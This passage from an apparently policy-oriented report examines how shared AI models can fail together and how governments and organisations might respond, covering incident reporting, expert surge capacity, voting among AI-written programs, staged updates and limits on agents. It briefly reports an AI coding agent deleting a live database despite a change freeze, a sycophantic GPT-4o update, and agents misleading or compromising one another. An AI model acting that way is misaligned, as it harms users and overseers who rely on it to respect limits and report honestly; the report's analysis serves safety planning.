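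Many sites would never file a report, because the harm at each one falls below the threshold. SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. If a model attacks the computers of forty hospitals and two patients at each are seriously injured, there are 80 injuries if the attacks count as one incident, but only two per incident if they count separately. Sidhu and colleagues list how to count one model's harm across many deployments as an unsolved question. DORA requires financial firms to group incidents with the same root cause, but each firm groups only its own, so two banks with the same faulty model still submit separate reports.

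When reports are scattered across authorities, a shared fault can go unnoticed. If a fault affects 200 deployments and each has a 5% chance of producing a report, there will be about ten reports. If the deployments are divided evenly among 20 authorities, each authority will receive half a report on average, and the chance that at least one receives three or more is only about 25%. A shared inbox would receive all ten, but its staff would notice the connection only if the reporting form asked for the model's name and version.

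The provider could make the connection much sooner. But Gomez and colleagues point out that developers see most hazards first and have the least incentive to report them. Developers also don't see everything. In one study that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people rather than automatic monitors reported 38.3% of incidents in AI cloud services.

Other industries have found ways to encourage reports. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied nine of them and found that a single reporting system rarely succeeds at both punishing companies and helping them learn. The US aviation regulator therefore has NASA collect voluntary safety reports, since NASA can't fine airlines. A similar body for AI might receive reports of failures that fall below every legal threshold. Under the current rules, official reports are more likely to confirm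 a common cause weeks later than to reveal it on the first day.

### How long it takes to bring in experts

Most people who could diagnose a failing model work outside government. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, by O'Brien, Williams and colleagues, examines how quickly the US government could bring them in temporarily. According to the paper, even fast-track hiring routinely takes three to six months. A Secret clearance usually takes several months, and a Top Secret clearance with access to the most sensitive material can take from six months to over a year. An expert whose hiring began on the day GPT-4o became sycophantic, or the day Claude Fable 5 disappeared, would have arrived long after the episode ended.

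Each hiring route has its own obstacle. One excludes employees of for-profit companies, which rules out the staff of the leading AI developers. Another doesn't let outside experts do work that regular employees already do. Many specialists can't get a security clearance because they aren't US citizens, and others have a conflict of interest because they own shares in AI companies.

The report describes seven possible crises, such as the theft of a dangerous model or a hidden backdoor in the software that protects the power grid, and lists the experts each would require. All seven need people who test and evaluate models, and six need safety researchers. Responders to two simultaneous crises would therefore compete for the same specialists, even if one crisis involved a weapon and the other a water supply. According to the report, agencies could end up bidding against each other, and employers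 would probably resist lending staff whom the crisis had made more valuable to them. Mutual aid between fire departments has the same weakness in a bad fire season.

Its most ambitious recommendation is a national reserve of experts who already have clearances, train together and have job protection like that of military reservists. A cheaper one is to keep experts on retainer through "zero-hour" contracts. None of its six recommendations specifies how many simultaneous crises to prepare for, although the reserve's necessary size depends on that number. Some members could also be unavailable when needed. If a third of them worked for one developer, they would probably be busy when that developer's model failed.

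The June 2026 White House memorandum gave officials 120 days to begin setting up an AI National Security Strategic Reserve of outside experts, but didn't specify its size. ARI's *America's Military Is Racing to Integrate AI. Does It Have the Talent?* recommends that Congress put such a reserve into law so that it lasts. In *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, Mahmood (2026) proposes a part-time Tech Force Reserve and a special hiring route for AI experts.

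### Plans without a number

Egan and colleagues propose expanding CAISI to 100 staff, with a budget of $59.2 million a year. The staff would include ten cyber experts, ten biology experts and ten people to liaise with companies and other governments. Keeping one desk staffed day and night takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people on 40-hour weeks, so the ten cyber experts could cover two desks if they did nothing else. Their main job would be to evaluate models, so in practice they could cover fewer.

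The same report proposes an AI review board with full-time members, the power to demand evidence and enough capacity for "multiple simultaneous investigations", but doesn't specify how many. The Cyber Safety Review Board, on which the proposed board is modeled, had up to 20 part-time members and completed three major investigations before the Trump administration dismissed its members in early 2025. Its inquiry into a breach at Microsoft took most of a year. More investigators would help people learn from several failures, but their work would come too late to contain any of them.

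Gomez and colleagues address an earlier step, deciding which incidents need international help. Their procedure uses eight criteria to classify each incident as *escalate*, *alert* or *discard*. Some events, such as the theft of a model's weights, are classified as *escalate* even before anyone is harmed. Another criterion groups incidents that share a root cause so that they are judged together, as a common-cause failure requires.

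The paper applies the procedure to ten incidents and classifies five as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard". Grouping made a difference in two cases. In one, Grok users had created sexualised images of people without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour, and no single image would have met the threshold. The other was psychological harm among chatbot users. But neither case reached the required severity in any one category of harm on the paper's own scale, so the decision to escalate depended partly on judgement. The procedure also has no rule for ranking several incidents that qualify in the same week.

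Mengesha and colleagues ask what a government would need to be able to do in many different crises, without predicting which will happen. In their August 2026 pilot, they pair actions with targets, such as "contain" with "computing power" or "deployed models", to define 65 capabilities. For each of 28 scenarios, raters judge whether a capability is relevant, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything could replace it. They then score how much it would help and what harm it might do to others.

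The team only had time to rate 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and considers the results tentative. It judged that governments would have to prepare all but one of the 13 in advance. In scenarios where humans lose control of an AI system, up to 12 of the 13 were irreplaceable, so a government that lacked one of them might fail even if it had the rest. Coordination capabilities ranked near the top under most of the priorities a government might choose. The team therefore recommends naming a lead institution for each type of crisis now, which would cost little.

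The pilot covers whether a government needs a capability, but leaves for future work how much of that capability the government has. A government with one team that can shut down rogue software would pass the test in every scenario, but it would need two teams if two such emergencies happened at once. An audit could add a column for the number of incidents each capability can serve at once, and the lowest number among the irreplaceable capabilities would be the limit for the whole response.

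Mengesha's separate proposal for a public registry might expose the same weakness sooner. AI developers, cloud companies and agencies would each file a plan stating what they would do in a given scenario, what would trigger that response and which resources they had committed. A registrar could notice that four plans relied on the same twenty specialists. Companies may resist because a published commitment limits their freedom. Mengesha therefore suggests rewards such as easier access to government contracts.

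### Exercises

CISA's partnership with industry ran two tabletop exercises on AI in 2024, in which participants talked through a simulated incident. The first, in June, brought together the FBI, the National Security Agency, companies including Microsoft and OpenAI, and observers from four other countries. The two exercises led to a guide for sharing information about AI security incidents, published in January 2025. No public account shows that either exercise, or any since, simulated several AI incidents at once.

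Organisers could test a response to concurrent incidents without making the scenario more elaborate. They could start a second incident at a different provider on the afternoon of the first, and see which people both response teams try to call. An exercise with a single incident can't reveal this overlap, because everyone on the contact list is free.

International practice is probably weaker still. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries from public information and found particularly clear gaps in emergency response and cross-border exercises. Fewer than 30% of the countries (at most seven) had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Some countries may have unpublished arrangements, but foreign agencies that don't know about them can't use them in an emergency.

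### Existing emergency agencies or a new AI body?

Agencies that handle all kinds of hazards already have control rooms, legal powers and experience with overlapping floods, cyberattacks and epidemics. Much of their work would be the same whatever caused the emergency. A hospital that has lost its records system needs staff, paper forms and somewhere to send patients, whether a fire or a faulty AI model caused the loss. An all-hazards agency can also use its staff for other emergencies between AI crises, when an AI-only body would sit idle.

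The planning pilot offers some support for this approach. Its raters thought existing institutions could partly handle crises in which AI helps someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. They were much less confident about a loss of control over AI or the use of AI to seize power. Britain and the United States already assess their emergency capabilities across many hazards, and the British assessment covered 23 in 2026.

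General emergency agencies can still prepare for the wrong things. An American list of emergency capabilities was skewed toward terrorism because 12 of the 15 scenarios behind it concerned terrorism. Britain's national risk register treats AI as a long-term pressure instead of a possible sudden emergency, so planners who start from the register may never consider who would respond to an AI emergency.

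The better choice depends on what goes wrong. An all-hazards agency with a small AI team is well suited to a single fault at thousands of sites, where most of the work is local. Three unrelated AI failures in the same week would need three diagnoses, and such an agency wouldn't have enough specialists to make them. The Institute for Law & AI argues for a reserve of specialists because hiring enough of them permanently would be expensive and their knowledge would quickly go out of date. Existing agencies could run the response and call on that reserve, but someone would first have to decide how many failures it must cover at once.

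## Reducing joint failure before it happens

The number of failures responders must handle at once depends partly on what organisations did beforehand. A preventive measure helps only if it removes a shared dependency that would have made deployments fail together. For example, adding a second provider does little to prevent a shared error if both providers' models learned the same false claim from the same websites.

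| Measure | What it can prevent or limit | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| A second provider | Outages, bad updates and withdrawals at one company | Errors that both models make, and infrastructure that both companies use |
| A different kind of system, such as ordinary code that checks doses | Errors that language models have in common | Errors outside its rules |
| Staged updates | Bad updates, if the first users notice them | Errors from the original training, and most attacks |
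| Limits on what agents may do | Irreversible actions | Wrong advice that people follow |
| Separated networks | Spread from one system to the next | Faults that every part already contains |
| Manual or simpler fallbacks | Loss of service, whatever the cause | Wrong output that nobody notices |

Separate contracts don't guarantee separate infrastructure either, as the probable link between Claude and Grok through SpaceX's Memphis site showed.

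### Programs written by separate teams

Engineers tried to make software failures independent long before language models existed. In *N-version programming*, first proposed in 1978, several teams write the same program from one specification, all the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority's answer. If three versions fail independently, each on one input in 1,000, the majority fails on about three inputs in a million. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), the method stayed mostly in safety-critical systems because N versions cost about N times as much as one.

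*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 tests and then ran on a million random inputs. The versions were individually very reliable, as *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) later stressed. But several failed on the same input far more often than independence would predict. A few kinds of mistake, mostly in geometry, caused most of the overlap.

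When supporters of the method objected, Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that they had tested only the hypothesis of statistical independence. Their result left open whether voting among dependent versions was still worthwhile.

### Forty-eight versions written by AI

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment in June 2026 with AI agents in place of students. It combined five agent products, 23 models and three programming languages to get 69 attempts at the original specification. Of these, 48 passed the 200 tests and were then tested on a million random inputs.

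At least two versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Yet majority voting, tested on every possible group of three versions, reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

Both results hold because a vote removes mistakes that only one member makes but keeps those that two members share. The published totals fit exactly if 18 of the 48 versions made one mistake that affected the same 419 inputs, and two others shared a mistake on ten more. The averages then break down as follows:

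| Average failures per million inputs | One version | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| From the mistake that 18 versions share | 157 | 131 |
| From all other mistakes | 230 | less than 0.1 |
| Total | 387 | 131 |

Voting eliminated almost all the other mistakes but only a sixth of the failures caused by the shared one. A single version has a 38% chance of being one of the 18 with the shared mistake, and a group of three has a 31% chance of containing at least two of them. If the versions had failed independently at the same rates, a majority would have failed on about 0.3 inputs per million instead of 131.

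Much of the drop from 387 to 131 is also due to one program, which failed 10,469 times. Without it, by the same reconstruction, voting would have cut the average only from about 173 to 123.

Most of the failing versions contained the same geometry error. The specification requires the program to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but when the points form a long, flat triangle, a smaller circle can contain them. This mistake appeared in all three languages and in several agents' programs, so using a different language or agent gave little protection. All 11 accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex were free of failures, so picking Codex would have worked better than voting. But a buyer could not have known that from the 200 tests, because all 48 versions had passed them.

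A single specification is a narrow basis for general claims, but *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covered 224 programming problems with twelve models. Voting among five versions raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain expected if the versions had failed independently. When all five came from the same model, the share was only 24%. Varying the prompts made almost no difference, and shared failures were more common on extreme inputs, such as the largest number a problem allows. These results fit the experiment with pairs of agents, in which using a different model weakened the link between failures but did not remove it. Voting also cannot exceed Chen's ceiling, because it cannot produce the right answer when every member is wrong.

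Testing can't establish that two systems fail independently when their joint failures must be extremely rare. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, by Butler and Finelli, makes this point about software that must almost never fail. To show with 95% confidence that two systems fail together less than once in a billion uses, testers would need about three billion trials without a joint failure.

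### Different kinds of system and manual fallbacks

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, says that a different vendor's name is weak evidence that a checker is independent of the system it checks. It matters more whether the checker tends to miss the particular flaws that system produces.

Suppose one AI system writes faulty code on 10% of tasks and a second system, which checks the code, misses 10% of flaws. If their failures are independent, 1% of tasks end with an undetected flaw. But if both fail only within the same fifth of tasks, each on half of them, the share is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 5%. Ghanem proposes comparing how often a checker misses the builder's flaws with how often it misses flaws that somebody planted independently. In this example, the rates are 50% and 10%, and the ratio of 5 would suggest to a buyer that the two systems fail on the same tasks.

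A program with fixed rules doesn't share a language model's tendency to make certain errors. A hospital could use one to compare every dose in a discharge summary with the prescription and hold back any summary in which they differ. This would catch a dropped decimal point whichever model wrote the summary, but not a wrong diagnosis or an error in the prescription. Ghanem makes the same point about mathematical proofs and automatic code analysers, which are independent of the model but cover only the properties someone has specified.

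Staff with paper forms are even less like a language model. They can keep working through an outage, a withdrawal or a known fault, provided the forms and instructions are not stored on the system that failed. However, their capacity is limited. Suppose a hospital needs 100 summaries a day, 30 of them urgent, and its staff can write 40 by hand. That is enough for the urgent cases, but if years of relying on AI reduce the staff's rate to 25, it no longer will be, and the hospital may not find out until the next outage. Ghanem cites an old finding that the more reliable automation is, the less practice people have when they must take over. A regular half-day without the AI would reveal the problem and help correct it.

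### Staged updates

In a staged update, the provider gives a new version to a few customers, waits, and continues only if nothing goes wrong. If Cloudflare had first sent its oversized file of November 2025 to 1% of its machines, the other 99% would probably have kept working while engineers withdrew it.

Catching wrong output requires a much longer wait than catching a crash. In the earlier example, a thousand clinics could together detect a rise in errors from 5% to 6% within a day. If only ten get the update first, they will find about 120 errors a day between them instead of 100, but that count normally varies by about ten either way, so one day's figures would be only a hint. After four days, they would have 80 extra errors against a normal variation of about 20, which is a good reason to stop the rollout. OpenAI finished releasing the sycophantic version of GPT-4o on the second day,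 but the problem became clear only on the fourth.

Delaying a security fix is risky, since attackers can study the fix while most customers are still waiting for it. Providers therefore have reason to roll out improvements slowly and urgent repairs quickly, even though a hurried repair may itself be faulty. Customers can also stagger updates themselves. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, advise organisations to validate an agent again whenever its base model changes. If customers keep the old version until they finish validating the new one, they will switch on different days.

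### Limits on agents and separated networks

In 2025 an AI coding agent deleted a live database even though its user had declared a freeze on changes. According to Ghanem, the vendor responded by separating test data from live data, improving rollback, and adding a planning-only mode. Unlike an instruction, a limit on the agent's permissions does not depend on the model's compliance, so it works even if the model is faulty or an attacker controls it.

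Some decisions are too urgent for a person to approve one by one. Ghanem suggests that an accountable person decide in advance which actions an agent may take at full speed, and include only those the organisation can reverse in time. A bank's agent might be allowed to hold a suspicious payment but need a clerk's approval before sending money to a new account. If a shared fault then hits fifty banks, payments will be delayed and customers will be angry, but the banks will still have most of the money.

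Separating networks helps mainly against cascades. If a compromised agent can reach four others and takes over each with a probability of 20%, it causes 0.8 further compromises on average, and an outbreak averages 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 agents. If the company divides its network so that each agent can reach only two others, these figures fall to 0.4 and about 1.7. Nagaraj and Lee show that outbreaks stay small when each compromise causes fewer than one more on average, and can spread through much of the system when it causes more than one.

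They also warn that agents can persuade one another through ordinary messages. If each agent in the divided network exchanges messages with seven others and has a 10% chance of misleading each one, that adds 0.7 to the 0.4. The total of 1.1 is above the threshold again, so a company has to count messages as well as network connections.

Using different software in each part of a network can slow an attacker down, but *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (2021) finds that planners who assume flaws in different software are independent overestimate the extra effort an attacker needs. Separating the parts of a network also doesn't help once every part has installed the same bad update.

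### When response comes too late

Nagaraj and Lee, who work at the US Federal Reserve but are not writing on its behalf, argue that monitoring and response cannot replace prevention where harm is irreversible. They measure risk by *expected shortfall*, here the average loss in the worst 1% of an agent's tasks.

In their example, an agent has a 0.59% chance per task of taking an irreversible action that costs at least $50,000. Such actions make up 59% of the worst 1% of tasks, so the expected shortfall is at least

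$50,000 × 0.0059 ÷ 0.01 ≈ $30,000

The company tolerates only $2,500. Even if better detection and backups eliminated the recoverable losses, the $30,000 would remain. The company can meet its limit only by making most of these actions impossible. Nagaraj and Lee chose the numbers for illustration rather than estimating them from real deployments, so the example does not show how large the risk is.

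The argument depends on review being unable to stop an irreversible action before it happens. That is true when an agent sends payments instantly, but a clerk could stop payments that are held for approval. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that if review blocks a share of these actions, the minimum loss falls by the same share and review can partly replace prevention. But in their simulation, the irreversible losses were often far above $50,000 and the expected shortfall was about $148,000, so review would have to block more than 98% of the actions to reduce that shortfall to $2,500.

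Incident response can still limit how often agents repeat an irreversible action. Suppose a faulty update makes fifty agents each send one wrong payment an hour. A team that stops them after two hours can't recover the first 100 payments, but it prevents another 1,100 over the next 22 hours. The case for prevention is strongest when a single action is catastrophic or all the agents act within seconds.

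Nagaraj and Lee recommend limiting dependence on any single model before something goes wrong, because the risk from a shared fault does not average out as more agents use the model. By their analysis, some harms can also be addressed more easily by removing the dangerous permission from every agent and keeping the shared model.

### Why organisations still choose the same model

Each organisation may have good reason to choose the most accurate model available, even if everyone would be better off with more variety. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that this can happen in hiring without any outage or fault.

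In a small example, two firms each hire one person, in random order, from three candidates. Ann is worth 100 to either firm, Bo 50 and Cy nothing. Each firm's own ranking is right 40% of the time, swaps Ann and Bo 30% of the time, and swaps Bo and Cy 30% of the time. A shared algorithm is more accurate, with the right ranking 50% of the time and each mistake 25% of the time, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The table shows the average value of the person a firm hires.

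| | Other firm uses its own ranking | Other firm uses the shared algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own ranking | 69.8 | 68.1 |
| Firm uses the shared algorithm | 71.9 | 68.8 |

The shared algorithm is the better choice whatever the other firm does, so both firms adopt it and get 68.8 each, although they would have got 69.8 each with their own rankings. Separate rankings do better because different mistakes can cancel out. If the first firm wrongly hires Bo, the second firm's mistake of ranking Cy above Bo does no harm, because Bo is already taken and the second firm hires Ann.

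The loss in this example is only about 1.4%. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, also call the loss in the original model modest and note that it arises only under particular conditions. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) finds no grave risk to overall welfare in a similar hiring market. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that results can improve greatly when firms use the algorithm's output strategically instead of just following it.

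These studies examine the quality of hiring decisions and don't cover shared outages, which create a similar conflict of interest. A hospital that switches to the most reliable provider reduces its own risk, but it also increases the number of sites that will need help at the same time when that provider fails. The hospital has no reason to take this into account unless an insurer or a regulator charges for it.

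### Training models to make different mistakes

Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, ask whether a developer with only one set of training data could produce several accurate models that rarely all fail on the same case. The answer depends on why the models fail. Some mistakes come from gaps in the data, and others from an unlucky *seed*, the starting number that determines the random choices made in training.

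Against unlucky seeds, the developer can train a separate copy for each customer with a new seed. Cohen and colleagues prove that this works if the training method is stable, meaning that with the same seed, a fresh set of data would rarely change the answer to a given case. Suppose one copy gets a case wrong 5% of the time, and fresh data would change its answer 1% of the time. For at least 90% of possible training sets, the chance that three copies all get the case wrong is then at most

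(2 × 0.05 + √0.01)³ = 0.8%

Training each copy of a model with a different random seed can't make up for missing data. If a group makes up one in a thousand of the population, a sample of 3,000 people has a 5% chance of containing nobody from it, and every copy may then fail that group. Splitting the sample between two models doesn't reduce this risk, because there is still a 5% chance that neither half contains anyone from the group. The developer would need a sample of about 6,900 people to reduce the chance to 0.1%.

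The results apply to models that give yes-or-no answers and have not yet been extended to models that write text or to products built on the same base model. Training a leading base model several times would also be very expensive.

### The cost of variety and the cost of responders

A shared model has advantages that advocates of variety can overlook. Hedden and Raghavan argue that discrimination may be easier to find and remove when all decisions come from one algorithm. A shared model can also be tested more thoroughly. If testers run 12,000 cases on one model without a failure, they can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than one case in 4,000. If they split those cases evenly among four models and again see no failures, they can be 95% confident only that each model fails on fewer than one case in 1,000.

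Sharing a provider can also reduce repair work, because a fault that affects every site only has to be diagnosed once. In the earlier staffing example, a fault hit twenty sites every 40 days and took 30 team-days each time, 10 for the diagnosis and one team-day for each site. Suppose instead that four providers serve five sites each, and each provider has its own fault every 40 days. Every site fails as often as before, but there are now four faults to diagnose, so the total doubles to 4 × (10 + 5) = 60 team-days every 40 days.

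Using several providers compares more favorably when nearly all the work is at the sites. If each site needs a team for 10 days whatever happens elsewhere, the total is 200 team-days with any number of providers, but with more providers the work arrives in smaller batches. The next table assumes that providers fail independently and that keeping a team ready costs a twentieth as much as the harm from lacking one.

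| Providers | Sites hit by each fault | Standing teams to hold | Time short of teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 2.6% |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 1.4% |
| 4 | 5 | 15 | 1.9% |
| 20 | 1 | 9 | 3.2% |

In this example, adding a second provider makes shortages rarer but doesn't reduce the number of teams needed, while using four providers reduces it by five. If a team costs £1,000 a day, that saves £5,000 a day, or £250 per site. On response costs alone, four providers are therefore worthwhile only if the extra contracts, testing and training cost each site less than £250 a day. Language models have made it much cheaper to write extra versions of a program, as Shape of Code points out, but someone still has to test and maintain each one.

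*Synergistic Security for the Industrial Internet of Things* (2018) treats spare components, varied components and stronger protection of each component as separate investments, each with its own cost. A planner could add response teams to the same budget, but would need to know how independent the providers are. If half of the faults hit all four providers at once, for instance because they rent the same data centre, the calculation again gives at least twenty teams, which removes the saving.
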